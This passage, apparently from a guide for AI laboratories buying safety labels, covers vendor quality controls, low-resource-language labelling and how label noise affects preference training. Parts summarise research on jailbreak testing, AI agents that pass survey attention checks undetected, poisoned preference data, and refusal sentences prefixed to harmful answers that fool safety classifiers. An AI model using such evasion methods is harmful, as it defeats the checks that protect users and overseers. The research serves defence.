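The laboratory should accept or reject each slice separately. Suppose a delivery has ten slices of equal size, nine with 3% bad rows and one with 30%. The average is 5.7%, so the whole delivery would pass a limit of 6%. Each slice needs a sample large enough to judge it alone. The contract should let the laboratory keep the nine good slices and pay nothing for the tenth until the vendor repairs it.

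### When there is hardly anyone to ask

In a small language, time limits double labelling more than money does. Maronikolakis and colleagues paid €1.50 for each post that a fact-checker found and labelled, and €1 for re-annotation, so second labels for 500 items would cost €500. If a vendor has only three qualified Igbo raters who each label 100 items a day, they need about 17 working days to label 5,000 items once and 33 to label them all twice. Labelling a tenth of the items twice is a reasonable compromise because it adds less than two days.

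Relying on one speaker to test a model in a given language is risky because results can vary widely between testers. Marx and Dunaiski had three native speakers of isiZulu try to get harmful answers from the same three models. One succeeded in 29% of conversations and another in 79%. Depending on which one it hired, a laboratory might have concluded that its safeguards were fairly strong or that they barely worked. The researchers had only one Swahili speaker, so they couldn't measure this variation in Swahili.

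If a vendor has only one rater, having that person relabel some items later will at least test their consistency. A university department or community group may be able to supply a second reader for a few days, and the laboratory should book that reader before the work starts.

There is also an ethical case against second labels, because each one requires another person to read something unpleasant. For this reason, Adam and colleagues did not run a formal agreement test on their Hausa data, and instead checked some labels against survey answers. Their ethics approval did not cover showing annotators large amounts of abuse without mental health support and clear rules for handling it. Onuoha and colleagues accept this reason but point out that, as a result, the data for languages with the fewest raters is checked the least.

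Choosing the duplicates well reduces the conflict between checking labels and limiting readers' exposure to harmful text. The random duplicates used to catch missed harm will mostly be harmless to read. Borderline cases are enough to test the guidelines, so an unmistakable graphic threat doesn't need a second reader. Skipping the check can also increase exposure, because someone may have to read the whole slice again if the labels turn out to be unusable.

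Raters also need proper working conditions. Three graduate students each labelled 400 model answers, many of them harmful, for Nawal and colleagues. They were unpaid volunteers, though they knew what to expect and could stop at any time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri limited their annotators' workloads and let them skip items. A laboratory with a commercial budget should also limit workloads and allow skipping, pay raters for the items they skip, and offer counselling in a language they speak. If the vendor still omits the agreement figure to protect its raters, it should say so for the slice concerned and name the check it used instead.

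## What vendor quality controls catch and miss

Vendors usually run their own checks before delivering a batch, from an entry test for raters to a review of finished work. They publish little about these checks, so research datasets are a better guide to common practice. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) covers 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. The researchers considered the quality management good or excellent in most cases and subpar in 30%. Few papers mentioned training annotators or running a pilot.

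### Entry tests

Applicants to annotate the first of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets had to take a training course and pass trial assignments, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Annotators for the specialist tasks in that paper's newer dataset also needed a relevant degree, software experience or fluency in the task's language.

An entry test adds little to the cost of each label because a rater takes it only once, and it keeps out people who can't do the task. But it measures one day's work, possibly done with a chatbot's help, and someone else may later take over the account. Degree requirements mean little unless someone verifies the degrees. A former manager said nobody did this for Scale AI's "Bulba Experts".

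Ratings from earlier jobs are a poor substitute for a test. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), which used Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit posts, found that the standard requirements of at least 1,000 completed tasks and 98% approval did not keep out workers who labelled without reading. The paper's explanation is that many employers on the platform approve bad work because they fear bad reviews from workers. The researchers then measured how often each worker agreed with the majority, discarded the labels of anyone below 25%, and had those posts labelled again. Later they admitted only workers with at least 20 labels and 50% agreement.

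### Gold items

A gold item is a task with a known answer, hidden among ordinary tasks to test the rater. For example, a vendor might insert a response that warns against mixing bleach and ammonia. The correct label under the guidelines is "safe", so the vendor can see which raters wrongly flag it.

Suppose raters must get eight out of ten two-way items right. Someone clicking at random passes in 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences of right and wrong answers, or about 5% of the time. A rater who is right 85% of the time fails about 18% of the time. If 900 such raters and 100 random clickers take the test, about 5 clickers pass and 162 honest raters fail. Using more items helps, especially with a lower pass mark:

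| Gold items | Pass mark | Random clicker passes | 85% accurate rater fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| 40 | 32 | 0.01% | 13.5% |
| 40 | 28 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The honest rater has a sizeable risk of failing even a 40-item test if the pass mark is 80%, because that is so close to their true accuracy. A 70% mark reduces that risk, and random clickers still rarely reach it over 40 items.

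Longer tests take time and money. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends making at least 5% of tasks gold. At that rate, a rater must complete about 800 tasks to see 40 gold items, and about $25,000 of a $500,000 contract goes to answers the vendor already has. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites another rule of thumb, which sets the number of gold items at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker would get 10 gold items for 100 labels but only 100 for 10,000, so testing is heaviest when the rater is new.

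In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that gold items should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. They use a reward model to find pairs with a clear winner, and experts can then check those pairs. In an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, they compared these pairs with obvious tests that included instructions such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got every gold item right were more accurate on ordinary pairs than raters who missed at least one, and this gap was larger for the realistic gold items than for the obvious tests.

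Items whose answers are certain are often easy, and *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that good and poor workers barely differ on easy tasks but differ clearly on hard ones. Easy gold items will therefore catch random clicking but may miss a rater who skims. To catch skimming, the vendor needs harder items whose answers experts have taken the time to settle, such as a long answer with dangerous instructions only in its last paragraph.

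Gold items also work poorly for demonstrations, which have no single correct text. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) notes that open-ended writing may need manual checks afterwards.

### Majority vote and Dawid-Skene

Majority voting can correct mistakes on ordinary items as well. In the earlier example of three hurried raters who each get 20% of items wrong independently, the majority's error rate is the chance that exactly two err or all three do:

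3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or about 10%.

Five raters reduce the error to 5.8% and seven to 3.3%. The vendor pays for every extra label, so halving the error triples the cost of labelling.

A majority vote can't remove errors that all the raters share, and real projects usually have both shared and independent errors. Suppose all the raters misread the same 10% of items, and each also makes independent mistakes on another 10%. A majority vote among three raters reduces the error rate from 20% to about 13%, but adding more raters can't bring it below 10%.

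A majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates each rater's skill from the labels themselves. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, usually the majority's, and calculates how often each rater chooses "harmful" when that answer is "harmful" and when it is "safe". It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

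For example, suppose the model has estimated that Anna is right 90% of the time and that Ben and Carl are right 60% of the time. Anna labels an answer "harmful", and the other two label it "safe". If half of all answers are harmful, the probability that this one is harmful is

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.8.

Anna's label outweighs the other two. If only 4% of answers are harmful, the same labels give a 14% probability that this one is, which is still high enough to justify sending it to an expert.

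The model also ignores the labels of a rater who marks everything "safe", because a label given to harmful and harmless answers alike carries no information. Like majority voting, though, the model assumes that raters err independently. If Ben and Carl misread a rule in the same way, the model may estimate that they are the reliable raters and reduce Anna's weight. One person with several accounts could also gain influence this way.

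Despite its advantages, this kind of weighting is rare in published work. Klie and colleagues found that most datasets used a majority vote, and only three reported using this weighting or another probabilistic method.

Vendors and laboratories also use repeated labels to filter data, which can make agreement look better than it was. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA bought from Scale AI. Three raters scored each answer, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly. NVIDIA then kept the three scores that agreed most. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after this selection, clearer guidelines and more checks. It rose to 0.791 after NVIDIA removed another 10% of samples because of disagreement. The vendor and the researchers together discarded about half of all annotations.

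Some of that increase probably reflects better work, but selection alone can raise kappa a lot. With two options and five raters, at least three always agree, so keeping the three most similar labels would give a kappa of 1 even if all five people clicked at random. Selection also raises kappa on HelpSteer2's five-point scale, though by less. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a kappa of 0.89 after similar filtering. Both datasets use a weighted kappa that penalises small disagreements lightly, so their figures aren't comparable with ordinary kappa for harm labels.

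### Human reviewers

Reviewers can notice problems that the labels alone don't show, such as a written justification that contradicts the choice. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the vendor, Scale AI, gave every annotation at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. NVIDIA then did its own quality check.

A real review is expensive because the reviewer also has to read both answers. Reading the two 500-word answers in the earlier comparison takes 4 minutes and 10 seconds, so two reviews require 8 minutes and 20 seconds of reading, more than the 7 minutes and 10 seconds the original rater needed. At $50 an hour, that reading costs about $7 per comparison. A vendor that charges only a few dollars per comparison probably can't afford two reviews of every item.

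Reviewers may also accept a plausible label because it is already there. The vendor can reduce this by hiding the first label until the reviewer has chosen one independently. Reviewers should be checked too, and *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes doing this by arranging workers in layers under a supervisor. The scheme is designed for tasks with objective answers, so it would be harder to apply to disputed harm labels.

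### Apple's error-prediction study

Vendors that can't review every label need to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) tested a way to predict this in an industrial programme at Apple, where all three worked at the time. Raters judged how well a search result matched a query for music, video or apps. For the query "Master of Puppets", the Metallica song would be "Perfect" and a Taylor Swift song "Unacceptable".

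The data contained 42,611 tasks completed by 751 raters in 23 countries. Experts who had helped develop the guidelines audited every task, so the researchers could compare each rater's label with an expert's. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict whether a label was wrong. Its inputs included the popularity of the query, the rater's recent error rate and experience, the time spent on the task and the label itself. Past performance and experience were among the most useful inputs.

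The predictions were moderately accurate. Given a randomly chosen wrong label and a randomly chosen correct one, the model assigned the higher risk to the wrong label 75% of the time for music and 65% of the time for video and apps. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

Even moderately accurate predictions of labeling errors made audits more efficient. About 10% of labels were wrong overall, but an auditor who checked the 100 music tasks with the highest predicted risk would correct over 40 labels, compared with about 10 in a random sample of 100. To catch 80% of the music errors, auditors would need to check roughly 3,000 tasks instead of 5,000.

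That is still nearly half of the 6,151 music tasks in the test set, more than most vendors are likely to review. The saving was probably smaller for video and apps, where the predictions were weaker. Search results also have clearer right answers than many safety questions, and Peters and colleagues expect guidelines for training language models to be harder to enforce.

A sample chosen for high risk will make the overall error rate look too high, so a vendor needs a separate random sample to estimate that rate. Auditors should receive the risky tasks in random order, since they may judge a task more harshly if they know that software flagged it.

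### Activity records and AI agents

Once the software is in place, recording timing, typing and pasting adds very little to the cost of a task, but someone has to investigate the behaviour it flags. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, and a vendor that investigated everyone who pasted would have many cases to review.

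Vendors can also insert attention checks, which tell people to choose a particular answer or test whether they have read a passage. These were designed to catch inattentive people and simple bots. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, PNAS) describes a survey-taking agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini, with an invented age, education and income and a memory of its earlier answers. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials, making ten errors across 20 different checks. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that tested for abilities few people have, such as reciting the US Constitution. Each survey cost about $0.05 to complete and typically paid $1.50.

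The 99.8% figure measures the agent's answers but not its ability to avoid detection through activity records. To save time, Westwood collected most answers without the part of the agent that imitates typing and mouse movements, and demonstrated the full process separately.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, examined which tests still detect AI agents. They gave a survey with 12 tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents and to respondents on seven platforms. Five tests worked well, and only 2.4% of the in-person respondents failed any of them. The best one, which examined typing speed, rhythm and pasting, flagged every run of the commercial agents working alone and none of the in-person respondents. On the platforms, failure rates on the five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical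 Turk, though some who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text.

Another study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, found far fewer agents. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool, which flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The researchers suspect that old-fashioned scripts produced the flagged answers, because those answers were poor and chatbots given the same survey outperformed people. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test Prolific's tool.

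How much of this applies to rating work depends partly on how well a vendor knows its workers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey is much easier than lasting on a platform that tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. Their argument is reasonable, although one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. It applies to vendors that keep similar records, but is weaker for rented accounts, which belong to real people.

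Rating work pays more than surveys, which makes it a more attractive target for people using AI agents. Zhang and colleagues had an expert with full knowledge of their tests build an agent, and the tests never caught the final version. They found this less worrying because the agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. But a rater on $50 an hour earns $18.75 in 22.5 minutes, so an agent with similar costs would make a profit. Raters also spend weeks on the same task page, so they have more time to work out the tests.

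A rater can also use AI without a fully automatic agent, by asking a chatbot for a verdict and clicking on it by hand. Zhang and colleagues say their tests may miss this. When people helped the commercial agent Atlas, the detection rate fell to 66.7%. If the task is only to choose between two responses, there may be no typing to examine. The survey results are good evidence that attention checks no longer prove that a person did the work, but they don't show how many raters at a vendor use AI.

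### Automated checks by language models

Vendors also use language models to check labels, at less than a cent per judgement. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Uber AI Solutions, a data-labelling vendor, that divides the written instructions into small rules and checks raters' work against them in real time. The system's F1 score was 0.749 out of 1 on an artificial test set. In real use, raters accepted and fixed 82% of the errors it flagged. This suggests that many of the flags were useful, although some raters may have accepted wrong corrections to avoid an argument. The 82% also doesn't account for errors the system missed.

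Models can also help find a rater who has misunderstood the task. For *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset about car adverts, researchers had a model label the same 5,440 records as the human raters. They had planned to flag only raters who agreed poorly with both the model and their colleagues, but this rule flagged nobody because too few raters had items in common. They removed two of the 44 rater identities for poor agreement with the model alone, after manually reviewing all 30 of their records. One of the mistakes linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket. The manual review matters because the two identities had only 6 and 24 records, which makes their kappa values, the measure of agreement, very uncertain.

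A common arrangement sends items to people only when a model is unsure, so it misses errors the model makes confidently. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared human and AI labels for detecting hate speech on TikTok. Classifiers trained on human labels were over 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors. With labels from two language models, the range was 11% to 30% for one and 21% to 39% for the other. All four language models in the study also flagged too much content about border control, so adding a second model would not have exposed that mistake. Still, $29 bought 25,000 AI labels, which trained better classifiers than $316 of human labels in three of four cases.

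### Which control catches which fault

In this table, "yes" means a control catches most clear cases when the vendor runs it properly, and "partly" means it catches some. The marks are judgements based on the evidence above, not measured detection rates.

| Control | Spam | Machine-written text | Haste | Ambiguous guidelines | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Partly | | | | |
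| Gold items | Yes | | Partly | | Partly |
| Repeated labels | Yes | | Partly | Partly | |
| Human reviewers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | |
| Activity records | Partly | Partly | Yes | | |
| Automated checks | Partly | | Partly | | |

Four controls do not reliably catch raters who use chatbots to do their work. An applicant can use a chatbot in an unsupervised entry test, or start using one after being hired. Chatbots will probably pass most gold items, especially those a vendor chose because a reward model was certain of the answer. Collecting repeated labels doesn't help because raters who copy the same chatbot agree with each other, and majority voting doesn't work for written demonstrations. Automated checks against the guidelines will pass any text that follows the rules, including machine-written text, and AI-detection software is too unreliable to use alone.

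The space for haste is blank because applicants try hard on an entry test but may rush later, when they are working through a queue with a timer running.

Four controls also fail to catch ambiguous guidelines. Entry tests and gold items normally use questions with settled answers, so they leave out disputed cases. Activity records show how long a rater took but not how the rater understood a rule. A language model that checks labels will usually apply one reading of an unclear rule throughout, so the output looks consistent even if the laboratory intended a different one.

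Vendor quality controls mostly miss biases that raters share. The entry test may reward the bias if the vendor's own staff wrote the answers. Having several raters label the same item reproduces it, and reviewers who had the same training are likely to approve it. Activity records look normal because the raters are working honestly. Automated checks may have the same bias, such as a preference for long answers. Gold items, which have known correct answers, can catch some shared biases. The laboratory can write some to test for a bias it suspects, for instance by pairing a short correct answer with a long wrong one, but they won't reveal a bias that nobody suspects.

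In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters from Scale AI usually said one answer was clearly better, while raters from another vendor, Translated, more often gave cautious judgements. The researchers suggest that Scale may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to be decisive. Easier prompts in the multilingual part could also explain the difference. Agreement was high at both vendors, so it did not reveal that their raters might be using the scale differently.

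### What the incentives reward

Reviewers who are paid per review have the same reason to rush as raters do. At $2 per review, someone who takes five minutes earns $24 an hour, and someone who approves everything after one minute earns $120. Rejecting work also takes longer if the reviewer has to write a reason and answer an appeal. A low rejection rate may therefore mean only that reviewers aren't checking the labels. To guard against this, the vendor can pay reviewers by the hour and put some deliberately wrong labels in their queue to see whether they reject them.

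Raters can learn to recognise gold items, particularly when a small pool is reused. If a vendor has 200 gold items and each rater sees ten a week, twenty raters who compare notes would on average have seen about 64% of the pool after one week. They could then answer those items carefully and click through the rest. Regularly replacing gold items makes this harder, and new ones can come from ordinary work that experts have since checked.

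A rater who can't recognise the gold items may still aim only for the pass mark. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that adding gold items helps much less when raters adjust their effort to the test. If a bonus starts at 80%, a rater who could score 95% has no financial reason to aim beyond a safe margin above 80%.

Agreement targets reward raters for guessing what others will say. For example, a rater might be 90% sure that an answer contains a dangerous detail but expect only 30% of colleagues to notice it. The honest label is "harmful", but "safe" is more likely to match theirs. Such targets may most penalize the raters who notice rare harms, which the laboratory is paying to find. Label Studio's *How to judge the quality of a vendor's preference data* also warns that raters can reach high agreement by all relying on length, a confident tone or neat formatting.

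### Accuracy figures in vendors' marketing

The same Label Studio page markets annotation software and data services, so its statements about the industry are also vendor claims. According to the page, review rates often drop under production pressure, and customers rarely hear about it. This is plausible, but the page includes no data to support it.

It also reports accuracy above 90% for a company called Scoutbee. It describes this in one place as the accuracy of Scoutbee's model on web documents, and in another as a success of combining automated checks with human review. Neither figure is an error rate for labels, and neither comes with a sample size or an explanation of who decided the right answers.

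Even a figure that does measure label accuracy can be misleading. Raters may score 95% on easy gold items and much less on ordinary work, and a vendor may calculate the figure after removing disputed items. The overall rate can also hide the errors that matter most. If raters label 1,000 answers, 40 of them harmful, and their only errors are marking 20 harmful answers "safe", they are 98% accurate but have missed half of the harmful answers. A laboratory should ask for separate error rates on harmful and harmless answers, and check them against its own sample.

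## How label errors change a trained model's safety behaviour

Some wrong labels get past every quality check, and the laboratory trains on them. Thousands of scattered mistakes may only weaken what the model learns, while a smaller number that share a cause can teach it the opposite of the guidelines.

### The arithmetic of flipped labels

Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and each label then flips at random with probability f. The data can show A as "chosen" because the rater preferred A and the label survived, or because the rater preferred B and the label flipped. Adding the two cases gives the preference the model sees:

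q = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − 2f)p.

Suppose annotators prefer one response over another with probability p, and a fraction f of the labels are flipped at random. The recorded labels then favour that response with probability q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, which is equivalent to q − 0.5 = (1 − 2f)(p − 0.5). Random flips therefore pull every preference towards 50% by the same factor, and reverse preferences only if more than half the labels flip. With p = 0.9 and f = 0.2, for example, q is 0.74, so the model is trained on a weaker preference in the same direction.

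This table shows how label errors affect a preference of 0.9. The score gap is the difference a reward model would learn between the two answers' scores, given enough such data.

| Labels flipped | Preference in the data | Score gap | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8× |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3× |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25× |
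| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |

The last column follows from a bound that Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proved in *Provably Robust DPO* for a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels. If a fraction f of the labels are flipped at random, a laboratory needs 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many pairs to keep the same guarantee. So $500,000 of comparisons with 20% random flips is worth about $180,000 of clean ones. The proof covers a simplified kind of model, so this is only a rough guide.

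A weaker preference can still matter for safety. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the score gap and β limits how far the model may drift from its starting point. Suppose a model is equally likely to refuse or comply with a dangerous request before training, and β is 0.5. Training on clean labels raises the odds of refusing to 81 to 1, so the model complies 1.2% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the odds are about 8 to 1, and it complies 11% of the time. A laboratory can lower β to compensate, but that also amplifies any other faults in the scores.

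### When the errors share a cause

Now suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, 5,000 of them about household chemicals. Raters misread a rule about warnings, and 60% of the chemical labels come out reversed. That is 3,000 wrong labels, or 3% of the dataset. Spread at random, they would lower a preference of 0.9 to 0.876, which hardly matters. But within the chemical pairs the preference becomes

0.6 + (1 − 1.2) × 0.9 = 0.42,

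and the model learns to prefer refusing over giving the warning.

This calculation assumes that the model treats chemicals as a separate subject. If it couldn't distinguish them from other subjects, it would learn the harmless average across all of them. Real models probably fall in between, because what they learn about one subject affects their answers on others. This can weaken the reversal, but it can also spread the mistake to questions about medicines or garden pesticides.

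A model's overall score may not reveal that bad labels have made it less safe. *SAFER* (2025) altered a small amount of preference data to target safety, and the resulting reward model's safety score fell substantially while its score on ordinary chat barely changed. Those changes were deliberate, which is a different problem from accidental labelling errors, but an average score can hide the effects of both.

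In a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Bhalla and colleagues tested how widely a consistent fault in training data affects a model's answers. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in a set of demonstrations, and made new preference pairs for 5% of the prompts in a second dataset, so that the desired answers all had one odd trait. When the trait was mentioning goblins, the trained model brought them up in about half of its answers, including those on unrelated subjects, according to *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's article about the research. By contrast, randomly flipping the labels on 5% of pairs would only have lowered a preference probability of 0.9 to 0.86.

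### Experiments with added noise

The random-flip arithmetic predicts a slow decline that speeds up near 50%, and early experiments found one. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports experiments on T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts and to answer requests for help. A larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences, and the researchers corrupted 5% to 50% of them before running DPO. They then measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model before DPO.

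When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong but did harm at 50%, when the labels carried no information.

Gao and colleagues also compared three patterns of error: labels flipped at a fixed rate, mistakes concentrated on pairs of answers close in quality, and preferences from a reward model with random errors in its scores. At the same noise rate, all three did similar damage. This result doesn't extend to annotators misreading a rule. In all three patterns, the better answer is at least as likely to be chosen as the worse one in every comparison, so the errors don't systematically reverse the labels for any category of pairs, as a misread rule can.

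Some common ways of making training more cautious did not reduce the damage from label errors. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model generally did not help, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made results significantly worse. Filtering out pairs with low-confidence labels helped with some kinds of label error.

Reward models seem more robust to label errors at first sight. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy, and the researchers call the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

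At the lower end of that range, a reward model could be little better than guessing. If it had been right on 70% of pairs, keeping 79% of that accuracy would leave it right on 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy also measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. Shen and colleagues found that flipped labels pushed the models' predicted preferences towards 50%, as expected mathematically. A reward model with smaller gaps between scores gives weaker guidance in the next stage of training, even if it ranks most pairs correctly.

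### A loss that corrects for flips

If the laboratory knows how often labels flip, it can adjust the training objective. In ordinary DPO, the loss that training minimises for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability of the recorded choice. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

[(1 − f) × loss as labelled − f × loss with the labels swapped] / (1 − 2f).

Suppose the model gives the truly better answer a probability of 0.9, and f, the fraction of labels that are flipped, is 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.105 if the label is correct and 2.303 if it is flipped. The corrected loss is −0.627 for a correct label and 3.035 for a flipped one. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss with a correct label. The errors cancel over many pairs, although the correction can't identify which labels are wrong.

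The method, called rDPO, assumes that every label flips at the same known rate, below one half. In practice nobody knows the rate, so researchers try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data. The correction also fails on the chemical example, because a laboratory that correctly estimated 3% noise overall would change the preference in that category from 0.42 to (0.42 − 0.03)/0.94 = 0.415, slightly further in the wrong direction.

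A newer method needs only an upper limit on the flip rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use the loss

−log[(e^d + a) / (e^d + 1)], with a = f/(1 − f).

Setting *a* to zero gives ordinary DPO. A larger *a* gives less weight to pairs that strongly contradict what the model has learned. If the model scores the rejected answer three points above the preferred one, the pair's weight is 0.95 out of 1 under ordinary DPO, and 0.12 when *a* is set for 20% label noise.

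In the experiments, 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels were flipped in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and in a set of Reddit summaries. GPT-5 then compared the trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. Each cell gives the trained model's win rates in percent at the three flip rates. UDPO is the new method. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), gives less weight to poorly fitting pairs without estimating the flip rate.

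| Model and data | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | UDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, helpfulness | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 88.0 / 89.3 / 84.4 | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 | 90.8 / 90.4 / 85.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, helpfulness | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2 | 78.8 / 72.9 / 68.1 | 80.2 / 77.7 / 68.2 | 83.4 / 81.2 / 73.0 |
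| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5 | 84.3 / 72.4 / 70.2 | 82.9 / 80.1 / 70.5 | 84.6 / 83.0 / 71.3 |

All three corrections beat ordinary DPO in every row, even without added flips. The original labels also contain mistakes, which may explain part of that advantage. These mistakes made the true error rate higher than the flip rate. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% or 40% of all labels at random would bring the total to 35% or 45%.

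These results measure general quality, so they don't show that a corrected loss makes a model safer. UDPO's theory assumes that every pair has one right answer, which isn't true of borderline harm, where careful raters can disagree. The theory allows the flip rate to vary from pair to pair, but the rate must stay below one half for every pair. The reduced pull could also cause a model to learn a rare safety rule poorly, because correct labels that contradict most of the data may be mistaken for errors.

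### Why demonstrations tolerate less error

In preference training, a flipped pair pushes the model in the opposite direction from correct pairs of the same kind, and the model learns to prefer the answer that most of the pairs favour. A demonstration has no rejected answer, so training makes the model more likely to write what the rater wrote. If one in ten demonstrations for some kind of request is harmful, a model that fits the data perfectly gives a harmful reply 10% of the time. If the preference pairs would all agree but 10% are flipped, the model gives a harmful reply 1.2% of the time, by the earlier calculation with β at 0.5.

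*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows the size of the danger by modelling deliberate contamination, in which customers of a fine-tuning service submit harmful examples. The researchers first trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 safety examples, then on 1,000 customer examples, which were mathematics problems mixed with harmful requests and harmful answers. For the bottom row, they instead trained the original base model on 1,000 safety examples and the 1,000 customer examples together. Lower harmful scores are better.

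| Training | No harmful examples | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data first, customer data afterwards | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| Both together | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 15.7 |

In the first arrangement, 100 harmful examples raised the score from 2.2 to 16.2, although the model had already seen 10,000 safety examples. By comparison, Gao and colleagues' preference-trained models lost little at 10% noise.

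The two experiments are not directly comparable, though, because they used different models and measures. The errors in the customer data were also consistent. Every harmful request had a harmful answer, so the error rate was 10% overall but 100% for harmful requests. Careless raters would more likely leave a mixture of good and bad replies to such requests. The bottom row suggests that correct examples in the same training run prevent much of the damage, even when bad ones are fairly common.

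A laboratory should therefore spend more on checking each demonstration than on checking each comparison, and most closely check those that respond to dangerous requests. It should also include sound replies to such requests in its last round of demonstration training, rather than rely on an earlier round to protect the model.

### Refusal wording as proof of safety

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from labels that are all correct. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues examined safety classifiers, the separate models that check whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. They added a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of harmful answers and changed nothing else. If someone asked how a thriller's villain could gas a flat, an answer giving the full method would be just as dangerous with an apology in front of it.

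The table shows how many of 282 harmful answers a classifier caught in their original form but passed as harmless when at least one of three refusal sentences was added. The control column uses three other sentences, such as one about the capital of France.

| Classifier | Training data | Lost after a refusal | Lost after a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
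| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard-7B caught only 67.4% of the harmful answers when they had no refusal sentence, and adding one made it miss more than half of those. More complete refusals hid more answers. "I cannot" alone hid 4.6% of them, and "I cannot fulfill your request" hid 21.4%. Refusals in the middle or at the end of an answer also hid harmful content from many classifiers, including some from Meta and Alibaba whose training data is not public.

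The training labels probably explain this. WildGuardMix has 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled "harmful". Developers often get their harmless examples from models that refuse and their harmful ones from models without safety training, so answers that apologise and then comply are rare. A classifier that checks only for an apology would label nearly all the refusals correctly.

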